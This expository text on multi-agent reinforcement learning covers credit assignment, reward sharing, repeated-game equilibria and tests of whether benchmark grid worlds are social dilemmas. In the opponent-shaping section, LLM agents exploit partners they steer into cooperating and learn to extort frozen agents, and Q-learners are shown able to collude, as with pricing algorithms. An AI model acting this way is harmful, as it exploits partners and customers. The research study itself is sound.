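
1 / (0.3√(N − 1))

This signal-to-noise ratio is about 3.3 for two agents, 1.5 for six and 0.3 for a hundred. Multiplying all rewards by N would not help, because it would increase the noise as much as the signal. An agent in a group of six needs about five times as many samples as an agent in a pair to judge its own actions equally well.

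This can produce the "lazy agents" mentioned earlier. Once one agent has learned to earn a reward, a partner that is still exploring may get in its way and lower the reward for both. If the partner stands still, the reward keeps coming, so standing still can seem like its best action.

Du and colleagues review two families of remedies. The first compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently and the others had not. In the method called COMA, agent i's learning signal is

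Q(a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′) Q(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of the joint action, and the sum averages over agent i's alternative actions aᵢ′. If one agent picks an apple while another stands too far away to affect anything, the distant agent's signal is zero, even though it receives half the reward.

The other family, value decomposition, learns a separate value for each agent's action and combines these values to estimate the team's reward. The simplest version adds them, which keeps learning manageable in large teams but cannot represent games in which an action's value depends strongly on the partner's choice. In the climbing game, the best additive fit to random play values each action by its average payoff, so both agents would pick C. A method meant to solve credit assignment can therefore bring back relative overgeneralisation. Later methods such as QMIX combine the values more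 flexibly.

*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) tested what happens when agents share only part of their rewards. An agent's credo is the weights it gives to its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward, which add up to 1. The researchers varied these weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 combinations, and gave every agent in a population the same credo.

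One of their test environments was Cleanup, in which apples grow in an orchard only if agents keep a nearby river clean. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple and nothing for cleaning. Six agents in three teams of two trained for 160 million steps, and the researchers ran each combination eight times. The table shows four of the 21 results.

| Own reward | Team's average | Everyone's average | Mean reward per agent per episode |
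|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 230.3 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 305.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 299.4 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 249.8 |

Fully selfish agents did worst of all 21 combinations. But agents with a 20% weight on their own reward earned 33% more than agents that shared everything, even though only the latter had perfectly aligned interests.

The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. With a 20% weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked. An apple is worth 1/6 to the agent that picks it under full sharing. With the 20% weight, it is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 1/3, twice as much, while apples that others pick are worth only slightly less. A cleaner that tries picking therefore gets a much clearer signal that picking increases its reward, but it still earns enough from the others' apples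 to make cleaning worthwhile.

Teams of two produced a similar division of labour. With an 80% weight on the team's reward, two of the three teams learned to have one member clean and the other pick. At 60%, only one team did so reliably, and the river had fewer than two full-time cleaners.

Radke and colleagues suggest that full sharing gave the weaker result because credit assignment gets harder as more agents share rewards. They did not test this explanation separately, for example by adding a credit-assignment method such as COMA to the fully sharing agents. Whatever the mechanism, the agents that shared all rewards had no reason to free ride, so their lower returns must come from a failure of learning or coordination.

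Their other experiment shows that learners can also cooperate when their incentives favour defection. Twenty-five agents in five teams played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners drawn at random from the whole population. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, and each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. When each agent's reward was its team's average payoff, it gained by cooperating with teammates and defecting against everyone else. The agents learned to cooperate with teammates, but almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders. Radke and colleagues attribute this to less variable rewards and to the strong positive feedback from cooperating with teammates. Another possibility is that sharing made the gain from defecting hard to detect, since avoiding the loss of 1 added only 0.2 to an agent's own reward.

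### Information that only one agent has

In Hanabi, no player sees all the cards. Researchers usually model such games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. A Dec-POMDP is a common-reward Markov game in which each agent receives its own observations and must choose its actions based only on its own history of observations and actions. Agents can plan together beforehand, but during play they can share what they see only if the game provides a way to do so.

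When agents cannot all see the full state, finding the best joint policy is hard even for a planner that knows all the rules and chooses every agent's policy. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete for a limited number of steps, even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If all agents can see the full state, a planner can treat them as a single agent with many joint actions and solve the problem step by step.

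The difficulty comes from the number of possible policy combinations. Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two possible observations after each step. Over five steps, it can encounter 31 observation histories, and a policy must choose an action for each. That gives 2³¹ policies, about 2 billion, and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations for two such agents. The planner cannot optimise one agent's policy first and the other's later, because an agent's best response to an observation depends on what its partner would do after each observation the partner might have received.

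Missing information can also limit what the best policy achieves. Suppose two agents each see a private coin toss and then choose left or right. They both earn 1 if they choose the same side, unless both coins show heads, in which case they must choose different sides. A planner that saw both coins would earn 1 every time. The agents can earn at most 0.75 on average, which they can get by always choosing left. The gap of 0.25 comes from what each agent can't see, so it isn't evidence of poor coordination. Researchers should therefore compare a team with the best policy for the information it has, though in large environments that policy is often unknown.

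### Does sharing rewards help?

Sharing rewards doesn't help agents that already have a common reward, such as two learners in the climbing game or two cooks with incompatible habits. It can help in a Stag Hunt, where an agent that hunts stag alone would otherwise bear the whole loss.

In the version with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, if the agents split their rewards equally, a lone stag hunter and its hare-hunting partner each get 1.5 instead of 0 and 3. By the threshold formula, hunting stag then has the higher expected reward if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 1/6, instead of 2/3. However, unlike in the earlier version with P = 1, hunting hares together remains an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to stag alone lowers each agent's reward from 2 to 1.5.

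Partial sharing also helps. Under reward exchange, the threshold in this game is s − 1/3, where s is the share each agent keeps. The table uses the same model of two gradient learners as before, with all starting probabilities equally likely.

| Share each agent keeps | Threshold | Starting pairs that learn to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 22% |
| 80% | 47% | 56% |
| 60% | 27% | 86% |
| 50% | 17% | 94% |

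These calculations agree with the title of a 2018 paper, *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, which Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer wrote. Prosocial agents count their partners' rewards as well as their own. In the two-learner model, even one prosocial agent makes a large difference. If one agent maximises the average of both rewards and the other maximises only its own, 65% of starting pairs learn to hunt stag. But the prosocial agent risks earning less. If its partner hunts stag half the time, it still prefers to hunt stag, which earns it 2 on average, while hunting hares would earn it 2.5.

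The model leaves out the difficulty of credit assignment, because its learners know exactly how each action affects their expected reward. This matters little for two agents choosing between two actions, but more for six agents in Cleanup, where sharing everything produced about a quarter less than sharing 80%. In the Stag Hunt, keeping 60% instead of 50% lowers the success rate only from 94% to 86%, so agents may be able to keep a clearer signal about their own actions with only a modest drop in success.

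The best amount of sharing depends on the environment, and developers rarely know it in advance. Radke and Tilbury therefore gave each agent a second, slower learning process that adjusts its credo. In preliminary tests on Cleanup, agents that started with a poor credo moved to a better one and learned a joint policy that earned the group more.

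## How repeated play turns a dilemma into a choice between equilibria

Sharing rewards changes what each agent receives in a round. Repeating a game can change the agents' incentives without changing those rewards, because a partner can respond later to what an agent does now.

### The weak pot, round after round

Suppose two agents play the weak pot repeatedly (R = 6, S = 3, T = 7, P = 4), see each other's choices and discount rewards by a factor γ per round. One way to cooperate is the trigger strategy: pay until the partner keeps its coins once, then keep forever. Against a partner that plays this way, paying every round is worth 6/(1 − γ) in total. Keeping earns 7 once and 4 in every later round, which is worth 7 + 4γ/(1 − γ). Paying is at least as good if

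γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/3

A betrayal gains 1 coin once and then costs 2 coins in every later round, so even fairly impatient agents do better by paying.

The table treats "trigger" and "always keep" as the two actions of a new game and gives the total discounted return for each pairing.

| Discount factor | Trigger against trigger | Always keep against trigger | Always keep against always keep | Trigger against always keep | Type of game |
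|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 7 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.9 | 60 | 43 | 40 | 39 | Stag Hunt |

At γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. By the earlier threshold formula, the trigger strategy has the higher expected return if the partner plays it with probability above 1/18, or about 6%. At γ = 0.5, the threshold is 50%.

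A high enough discount factor γ removes greed but not fear. At any γ, an agent that plays trigger against a permanent defector loses 1 coin in the first round and then defects too. Repetition can therefore turn this Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt but never into a Harmony game.

The argument also requires that the agents don't know which round is the last. If they did, both would keep their coins in that round, since nothing follows it. Neither would then have a reason to pay in the round before, and so on back to the start. Aumann and Sorin (1989) note in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* that mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome of a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however long it lasts. Interpreting γ as the probability of another round avoids this problem.

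### What the folk theorem allows

Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and see one another's past actions, a repeated game has an equilibrium for each set of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by mixing the outcomes of the one-shot game, and every player must get more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

In the weak pot, an agent can always get at least 4 by keeping its coins, so the theorem covers every achievable pair of averages in which both agents get more than 4. These pairs include 6 each and also 4.1 each, where the agents almost never pay. They can also be unequal. If one agent pays every round and the other pays only every second round, they average 4.5 and 6.5. The first agent may accept this because refusing would leave it with 4.

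This conflict does not appear when agents can choose only between a trigger strategy and permanent defection, because two patient agents both prefer cooperating to defecting forever. But each would rather have an equilibrium in which it cooperates less often than its partner.

Repetition doesn't guarantee a good outcome in a common-reward game either. Aumann and Sorin point out that in a game like the choice of file format, both players picking the worse option every round is still an equilibrium.

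### Short memories and common interests

Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which every equilibrium is good. In their model, each player is almost certain that its partner is rational, but leaves a small probability that it is an automaton, which follows a fixed rule. Their theorem has six conditions:

- The game has two players and one pair of payoffs that both strictly prefer to every other pair.
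- The players repeat it many times or discount the future only slightly.
- Each player gives a small positive probability to the other being an automaton.
- The automata respond only to the last few moves, up to a fixed limit.
- The possible automata include all those that repeat one action regardless of what happens.
- The players themselves use strategies that do not randomise.

Under these conditions, at least one equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium has payoffs close to the best outcome if the probability that a player is an automaton is small enough and the game is long enough. The memory limit applies only to the automata.

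The file-format game shows why this works. Suppose both programs keep using the old format, which earns them 3 each instead of 4. One of them could start using the new format every round, as a simple automaton would. Its partner would come to believe it faces such an automaton and would switch as well. Both would then earn 4, so staying on the old format is not an equilibrium.

The partner must be willing to experiment to find out what it is facing. Experimenting is safe with short-memory automata because they soon forget a wrong move. If some automata had long memories, one experiment might bring permanent punishment, so the partner might not dare. Aumann and Sorin conclude that forgetting past grievances helps cooperation.

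The theorem applies to the Stag Hunt but not to the weak pot, where each agent's favourite outcome is to keep its coins while the other pays. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Aumann and Sorin discuss a 1982 result by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson about tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. If there is even a small chance that one player is bound to play tit-for-tat, the players cooperate most of the time in a long enough game, even if they know when it will end. Aumann and Sorin's reservation is that this result assumes tit-for-tat from the start, whereas they wanted cooperation to emerge from a wide range of possible automata.

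### Q-learners that remember one round

Equilibrium results describe agents that already have a strategy, but a learner has to find one. Against a partner that acts at random, an agent in the weak pot earns 1 coin more per round by keeping its coins, without losing anything in later rounds. A learner that starts among random partners therefore tends to learn defection first, even at γ = 0.9. A learner without memory also cannot punish a betrayal.

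Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied agents that remember only the previous round. Both agents use the same table of estimates, so each plays against a copy of itself. Four policies matter:

| Policy | After both paid | After both kept | After only one paid | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | keep | keep | keep | yes |
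| Grim trigger | pay | keep | keep | yes |
| Pavlov | pay | pay | keep | yes |
| Lose-shift | keep | pay | keep | no |

A policy is stable if, whatever happened in the previous round, it is the best response to a partner that also follows it, so learning can end there. Tit-for-tat is not stable because, after a one-sided defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting, and a patient agent would do better by forgiving its partner.

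Pavlov punishes a betrayal for one round. If one agent keeps its coins by accident, both keep theirs in the next round, and then both pay again. A deliberate betrayal gains 1 coin and costs 2 in the following round, so Pavlov is stable only if

γ > (T − R) / (R − P) = 1/2

This is stricter than the 1/3 needed for the trigger strategy because the punishment is shorter.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to Pavlov if some of their starting estimates are optimistic. Suppose γ = 0.9, so permanent mutual defection is worth 40. The agents begin by defecting, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection moves towards 40. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started slightly above 40, at 45 for example, they eventually try cooperating. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now follow the lose-shift policy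 and alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Alternating is worth about 49.5 to an agent that is about to defect. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above this, at 55 for example, the estimate for defecting eventually falls below the estimate for cooperating. The agents then cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes their strategy Pavlov. They keep this strategy because permanent cooperation is worth 60, more than they had estimated. If the two starting estimates had been 35 and 55, the agents would never have left mutual defection.

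This version of the proof assumes no exploration. With a little exploration and a small learning rate, the agents still reach a cooperative policy with high probability. In the experiments, cooperation was most common when the exploration and learning rates were both low, and the agents never cooperated when they explored 20% of the time. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, also learned the Pavlov strategy after initial training against a random partner.

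The proof depends on self-play. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which two separate learners also cooperated most of the time but kept switching between strategies.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a more general result for separate learners with a fixed memory length. If independent Q-learners start close enough to an equilibrium in which every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, and their learning rate is low enough, they keep playing it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Such equilibria can approximate almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, so learners can sustain 6 coins each, 4.1 each, or 4.5 for one and 6.5 for the other. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium they will reach from an arbitrary start.

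Both papers address the concern that sellers' pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high by punishing discounts. The sellers would then be cooperating at their customers' expense. Welfare in this game is the sum of the sellers' returns, so it leaves out what customers lose. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if several competitors used them.

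### Agents that anticipate a partner's learning

A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed during each update. Opponent shaping is a family of methods in which an agent takes into account how its behavior will change what the partner learns. The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, a naive agent tries to increase U₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent tries to increase

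U₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update it expects its partner to make. Punishing a defection now has an additional benefit, since it teaches the partner to defect less. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where naive learners defect.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists LOLA's drawbacks: it must know the partner's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it looks only one update ahead. M-FOS, a 2022 method, avoids these problems by treating a long series of the partner's updates as one extended game. The shaping agent learns from the results of the whole series, so it updates less often than its partner.

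Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this idea to a small language model from Google. They compared pairs of naive learners with pairs made up of one naive learner and one shaper. The naive learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated after every 100 and saw a running count of past outcomes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive pairs learned to defect. When a shaper replaced one of the agents, it steered its partner into cooperating and then exploited it. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hunting hares, and the average reward across all pairs was 1.30 per round. With a shaper, the agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 3.96. The results differ because the shaper's best outcome is also its partner's best in the Stag Hunt, but its partner's worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

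Two agents that try to exploit each other may end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its episodes with another learner and half with a simple program whose probability of cooperating after each possible previous round was chosen at random. The agents had to work out from a partner's moves which kind it was. They learned to cooperate with each other, even though they used standard learning methods and maximised only their own rewards.

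The researchers tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to identify its partner and adapt within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best response while taking more than half of the total reward. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, at first during episodes and then, as training continued, from the start of each episode.

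Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told who their partner was. Neither group had to learn to adapt during an episode, so a partner had little to gain from trying to influence them. The method is simpler than earlier ones because the agents need neither a model of their partner's learning rule nor a slower update schedule, but the results cover only two-player games.

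Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues applied to InvestESG, builds reciprocity into the update instead. An agent's advantage at a given step is how much better the step turned out for it than expected. With one partner, agent i learns from

Aᵢ + βγ × (agent i's discounted past advantages) × Aⱼ

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two agents' advantages at the current step and β sets the strength of the second term. Suppose βγ = 0.5 and an action costs agent i 1 but benefits its partner by 3. If agent i's past advantages add up to 2, the signal is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, the signal is −4 and it becomes less likely to.

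In the version of InvestESG where climate spending is 70 times as effective, Duque and colleagues found that these agents ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with strong environmental incentives. The agents also spent much less on climate mitigation while reaching about the same final level of risk, so higher spending did not mean better cooperation.

### A commons that can collapse

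In a repeated game, a partner has to punish defection, but in a changing environment the consequences can come from the environment itself. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) models a public good that can be in a prosperous or a degraded state. In the prosperous state, the agents play an ordinary public goods game, but each defector makes a collapse more likely. After a collapse, everyone receives a low payoff until the environment recovers. The agents respond only to the current state and cannot punish or reward one another.

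*Ecological Public Good*, from the documentation for the software package pyCRLD, gives an example in which the prosperous state is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0. Suppose each defector adds 10 percentage points to the probability of collapse per round, the reward in the degraded state is −5, and the probability of recovery is 1% per round. The table shows an agent's average discounted reward per round if each agent sticks to one action in the prosperous state.

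| Discount factor | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperate against a defector | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.55 | −1.66 | −2.54 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | −2.74 | −3.05 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.95 | 1 | −2.23 | −4.05 | −3.96 | Harmony |

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues call these three cases tragedy, coordination and comedy. At γ = 0.95, cooperating is best even against a defector, because it delays the collapse by enough to make up for the payoff lost by cooperating. In the weak pot, repetition alone could not make cooperating the best response to a defector.

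If the payoff in the degraded state is −3 instead of −5, the example becomes a Stag Hunt at about γ = 0.78. It never becomes a Harmony game, however patient the agents are, because a lone cooperator gains too little from delaying the collapse.

How patient the agents must be also depends on how far away the collapse is. In *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024), a lecture that reproduces the model, one round represents a year. If everyone defects, collapse comes after about 50 years on average, and recovery takes 10,000. With the same payoffs as before, including −5 after a collapse, the formulas give a Stag Hunt when γ is above about 0.97 and a Harmony game when it is above about 0.995. At these two discount factors, a reward 50 years away counts for 22% and 78% of an immediate one, respectively.

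Barfuss and colleagues found similar stages when they simulated two learning agents in this kind of commons from 250 random starting points for each discount factor. Below 0.7 both agents always learned to defect, and above 0.85 they always learned to cooperate. In between, the outcome depended on where they started. Learning was also slowest in this range, taking about ten times as long at 0.75 as at high discount factors. Two pairs of agents with almost identical starting points seemed to have settled on the same behavior for over 200 steps before one pair moved to cooperation and the other to defection, so stopping training during that period would have been misleading in both cases.

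### Has the dilemma disappeared?

One could object that these games were never dilemmas, because the Prisoner's Dilemma describes a single round, while the agents are playing a longer game in which cooperation can be in their own interest. The objection is correct for the commons at γ = 0.95, where each agent does best by cooperating whatever the other does. If the agents still defect there, the cause must lie in how they learn.

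The objection is less convincing for the repeated weak pot. The 6% threshold at γ = 0.9 suggests that almost any pair of learners should end up cooperating, but it assumes that they choose between only two ready-made strategies. Naive learners have to discover that their partner's behavior depends on their own, and they often learn to defect first. This happened to the naive pairs in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments and to the agents that Weis and colleagues trained without varied partners.

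A conflict of interest also remains, because an agent may be able to get more than an equal share. An extortionist prefers cooperation to mutual defection, but it prefers a larger share for itself to an equal split. A Stag Hunt has no comparable conflict, because both hunters have the same favourite outcome.

Even agents that have started to cooperate may not continue. If two agents play the unforgiving trigger strategy and each defects by accident in 5% of rounds, they have only a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without an accident. Pavlov recovers from accidents, but unlike the trigger strategy, it is not stable when the discount factor is between 1/3 and 1/2.

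A group's history can also matter. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during training, the learners switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. At 0.75, the same two agents in the same environment could therefore cooperate or defect, depending on what they had learned earlier.

Whether an environment is a social dilemma thus depends on more than its reward rule. The weak pot is a Prisoner's Dilemma at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.9 it can work like a Stag Hunt, but only if the agents remember what their partner did. A researcher who calls an environment a dilemma needs to state the discount factor and what the agents can observe and remember.

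## Testing whether a benchmark environment is a social dilemma

In Gathering, a small grid world from 2017, two agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other agent out of the game for a while. A hit brings no reward or penalty. Whether the agents' interests conflict also depends on how fast apples grow back and how long a removed agent stays out. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, an agent gains nothing by removing the other. If apples are scarce and a removed agent stays out for long, the shooter has all the apples to itself, so shooting may increase its reward.

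In the one-shot pots, each agent acts only once, so the banker's rule determines the payoffs. In an environment that lasts a thousand steps, an agent's return also depends on how the apples grow back, how the other agents respond and how skilfully everyone plays, and no single action counts as cooperating. Researchers therefore run experiments that compare a cooperative way of playing with a defecting one, measuring what an agent earns from each alongside different partners.

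### A payoff matrix made of policies

Leibo and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition when they introduced Gathering. A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies. Take a cooperative policy c, a defecting policy d and a starting state. If U(c, d) is the return an agent can expect when it follows c and the other agent follows d, then

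R = U(c, c), S = U(c, d), T = U(d, c), P = U(d, d)

The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some starting states, these four numbers satisfy the four inequalities that define a one-shot social dilemma.

Researchers need a measure of behavior and two cut-offs to sort policies into cooperative and defecting sets. In Gathering, the measure was how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

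Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They played the policies against each other in every pairing and averaged the returns over many episodes, until the four averages converged. They repeated this for many combinations of apple supply and removal time. Some combinations did not produce a social dilemma, but most of those that did had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed was present because an agent that removed a peaceful rival had all the apples to itself. Fear was present because a peaceful agent with an aggressive partner got no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some.

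In Wolfpack, the other environment, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is higher if both wolves are within the radius. The measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves present at a capture. Depending on the radius and the extra reward when both are present, Wolfpack had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Snowdrift game or a Stag Hunt.

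The payoff matrix doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. In Gathering, defecting is harder because an agent must aim at a moving rival, while in Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because the wolves must coordinate. So agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, even though both environments can be Prisoner's Dilemmas. Unlike in the repeated pot, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily in both environments. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the shooter collects apples undisturbed.

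### Diagrams for larger groups

With seven agents, four numbers are no longer enough, because an agent's return depends on how many of the others cooperate. Edward Hughes and colleagues published a many-player version of the definition in 2018, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, use it to test a suite of nine environments. Let C(x) be the average return of a cooperator when x of the other agents cooperate, and D(x) that of a defector. A game with N agents is a sequential social dilemma if:

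1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so everyone prefers full cooperation to full defection
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so a cooperator would rather be among cooperators than among defectors
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both

A Schelling diagram plots C and D against x. Thomas Schelling introduced it in 1973 to analyse choices such as whether hockey players wear helmets. To draw one for a learning environment, researchers:

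1. obtain a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, usually by training agents on different rewards
2. stop all learning and form groups with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N cooperators
3. let each group play many episodes and average the returns of cooperators and defectors separately
4. plot the two lines and check the three conditions

The public goods game needs no training, so it shows what to look for. With four agents, 4 coins each and a multiplier of 1.5, the returns are:

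| Others who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from paying, C(x) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Return from keeping, D(x) | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

The line for keeping is 2.5 coins higher throughout, so there is both fear and greed. But the right end of the line for paying (6) is higher than the left end of the line for keeping (4), so all four agents would be better off if they all paid than if they all kept their coins. With a multiplier of 6, the line for paying would be 2 coins higher throughout, and the game would not be a dilemma.

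The many-player conditions have no counterpart to 2R > T + S, so a game can meet them even if the group does best when somebody defects. The diagram also reduces a long game to a single choice between two ready-made policies, much as the earlier analysis of the repeated pot did with "trigger" and "always keep", so it leaves out any third policy that could earn more than either.

### What the environments reward

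| Environment | What agents earn | How an agent can gain at the others' expense |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 1 per apple | removing the rival |
| Wolfpack | a reward for each wolf near a capture, higher if both are there | capturing without waiting for the partner |
| Harvest | 1 per apple, but apples grow back only near other apples | picking the last apples in a patch |
| Clean Up | 1 per apple, but apples need a clean river | leaving the cleaning to others |
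| Coins | 1 per coin, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | taking the other's coins |

In SocialJax's version of Harvest, an empty spot has a 2.5% chance per step of regrowing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.5% if there are two, 0.1% if there is one, and 0% if there are none. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but the patch then stops producing apples for everyone.

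By a simple estimate, the payoffs in Coins are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose 100 coins appear, half in each agent's colour, and the agents split evenly any coins that both pursue. If each takes only its own colour, each earns 50. If both take everything, each collects 50 coins but loses 2 for each of the 25 coins of its colour that the other takes, and so ends with 0. If only one takes everything, it earns 75 and the other ends with −25.

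Melting Pot, a suite of test environments from 2021, includes versions of Harvest, Clean Up and Coins, along with several coordination tasks. In Collaborative Cooking, which adapts Overcooked, all cooks receive the same reward for each dish. In the two-player version of Pure Coordination in the Matrix, both players earn a reward if they have collected the same resource. Rationalizable Coordination works the same way, except that some matches give a larger reward than others.

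The reward rule is enough to show that these tasks are not social dilemmas, because the agents always receive identical rewards. A Schelling diagram could mislead here, because Rationalizable Coordination, like the choice of file format, passes the test for a dilemma if a researcher labels collecting the resource with the highest reward as cooperation and collecting a worse one as defection.

### Trained, prompted and restricted agents

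Guo and colleagues took SocialJax's cooperative policies from agents trained on a common reward and its defecting policies from agents trained on their own rewards. They evaluated the mixed groups over 30 episodes. They also assigned each environment to a classic type of dilemma, and for five of the nine that type was a two-player game:

| Environment | Classic game | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|---|
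| Coins | Prisoner's Dilemma | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Prisoner's Dilemma | mainly greed |
| Mushrooms | Snowdrift | fear |
| Coop Mining | Stag Hunt | mainly greed |
| Gift Refinement | Stag Hunt | fear |

A Prisoner's Dilemma should show both fear and greed, Snowdrift only greed and a Stag Hunt only fear. By that standard, only Gift Refinement clearly matches its label. In Coop Mining, a defector can earn more than the cooperators, even though the rules resemble a Stag Hunt, in which nobody gains by leaving a group of cooperators. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or mine gold with one to three others for 8 each. Agents that cooperate on gold tend to neglect the iron, which leaves plenty for a defector.

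SocialJax's diagram for Clean Up shows greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so a defector has nothing to exploit until three others clean. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew diagrams for smaller versions of Clean Up and Coins and for grid worlds based on the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, and they report that all four are suitable extensions of classic games.

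Two newer tests obtained their policies without training separate cooperators and defectors. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Harvest and Clean Up hidden rules that vary from episode to episode, and had the language model GPT-6-Luna play all five agents. The prompts differed only in telling cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, an agent scored higher by defecting, however many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, agents had an incentive to defect out of greed but not out of fear. A lone cleaner scored higher than an agent in a group where everyone defected, since without cleaning there are no apples. In this respect, OpenCleanup resembles Snowdrift.

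Prompting avoids the risk that agents never discover how to cooperate, but the results still depend on how well the model plays its assigned role. The number of runs was also small. Each mix of cooperators and defectors played with three sets of hidden rules, while each environment has more than 57 million possible sets.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tests two variants each of Coins and Harvest, all with unequal agents. In one variant of each environment, some agents earn 1.5 per item and others 0.5. In the other, one type of agent has actions with a different effect, such as a wider beam. The researchers used rules to enforce cooperation. In Coins, cooperators could not pick up the other agent's coins. In Harvest, they could not pick apples where few were left or fire their beam. The researchers drew separate lines for each type of agent and concluded that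 all four variants are social dilemmas.

The choice of definition matters for one of these variants, Coins with unequal rewards. When the advantaged agent takes a coin of the other's colour, it earns 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The total would also have risen by 0.5 if the disadvantaged agent had picked up the coin itself, so the advantaged agent's defection leaves the group no worse off on that coin. When the disadvantaged agent takes a coin of the other's colour, it gains 0.5 and the other loses 3, so the total falls by 2.5. The inequalities that Demir and colleagues checked compare only each agent's own returns, so they don't capture this difference. A definition that requires every act of cooperation to raise welfare might exclude the variant.

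### Lowering the share that agents keep

A Schelling diagram can show that agents gain by defecting, but not how much of their reward they would have to share before they stop defecting. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the self-interest level of three Melting Pot environments: Commons Harvest and Clean Up, with seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms, with five.

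They apply the stricter definition of a dilemma from their work on one-shot games, in which cooperating must raise welfare whatever the others do.

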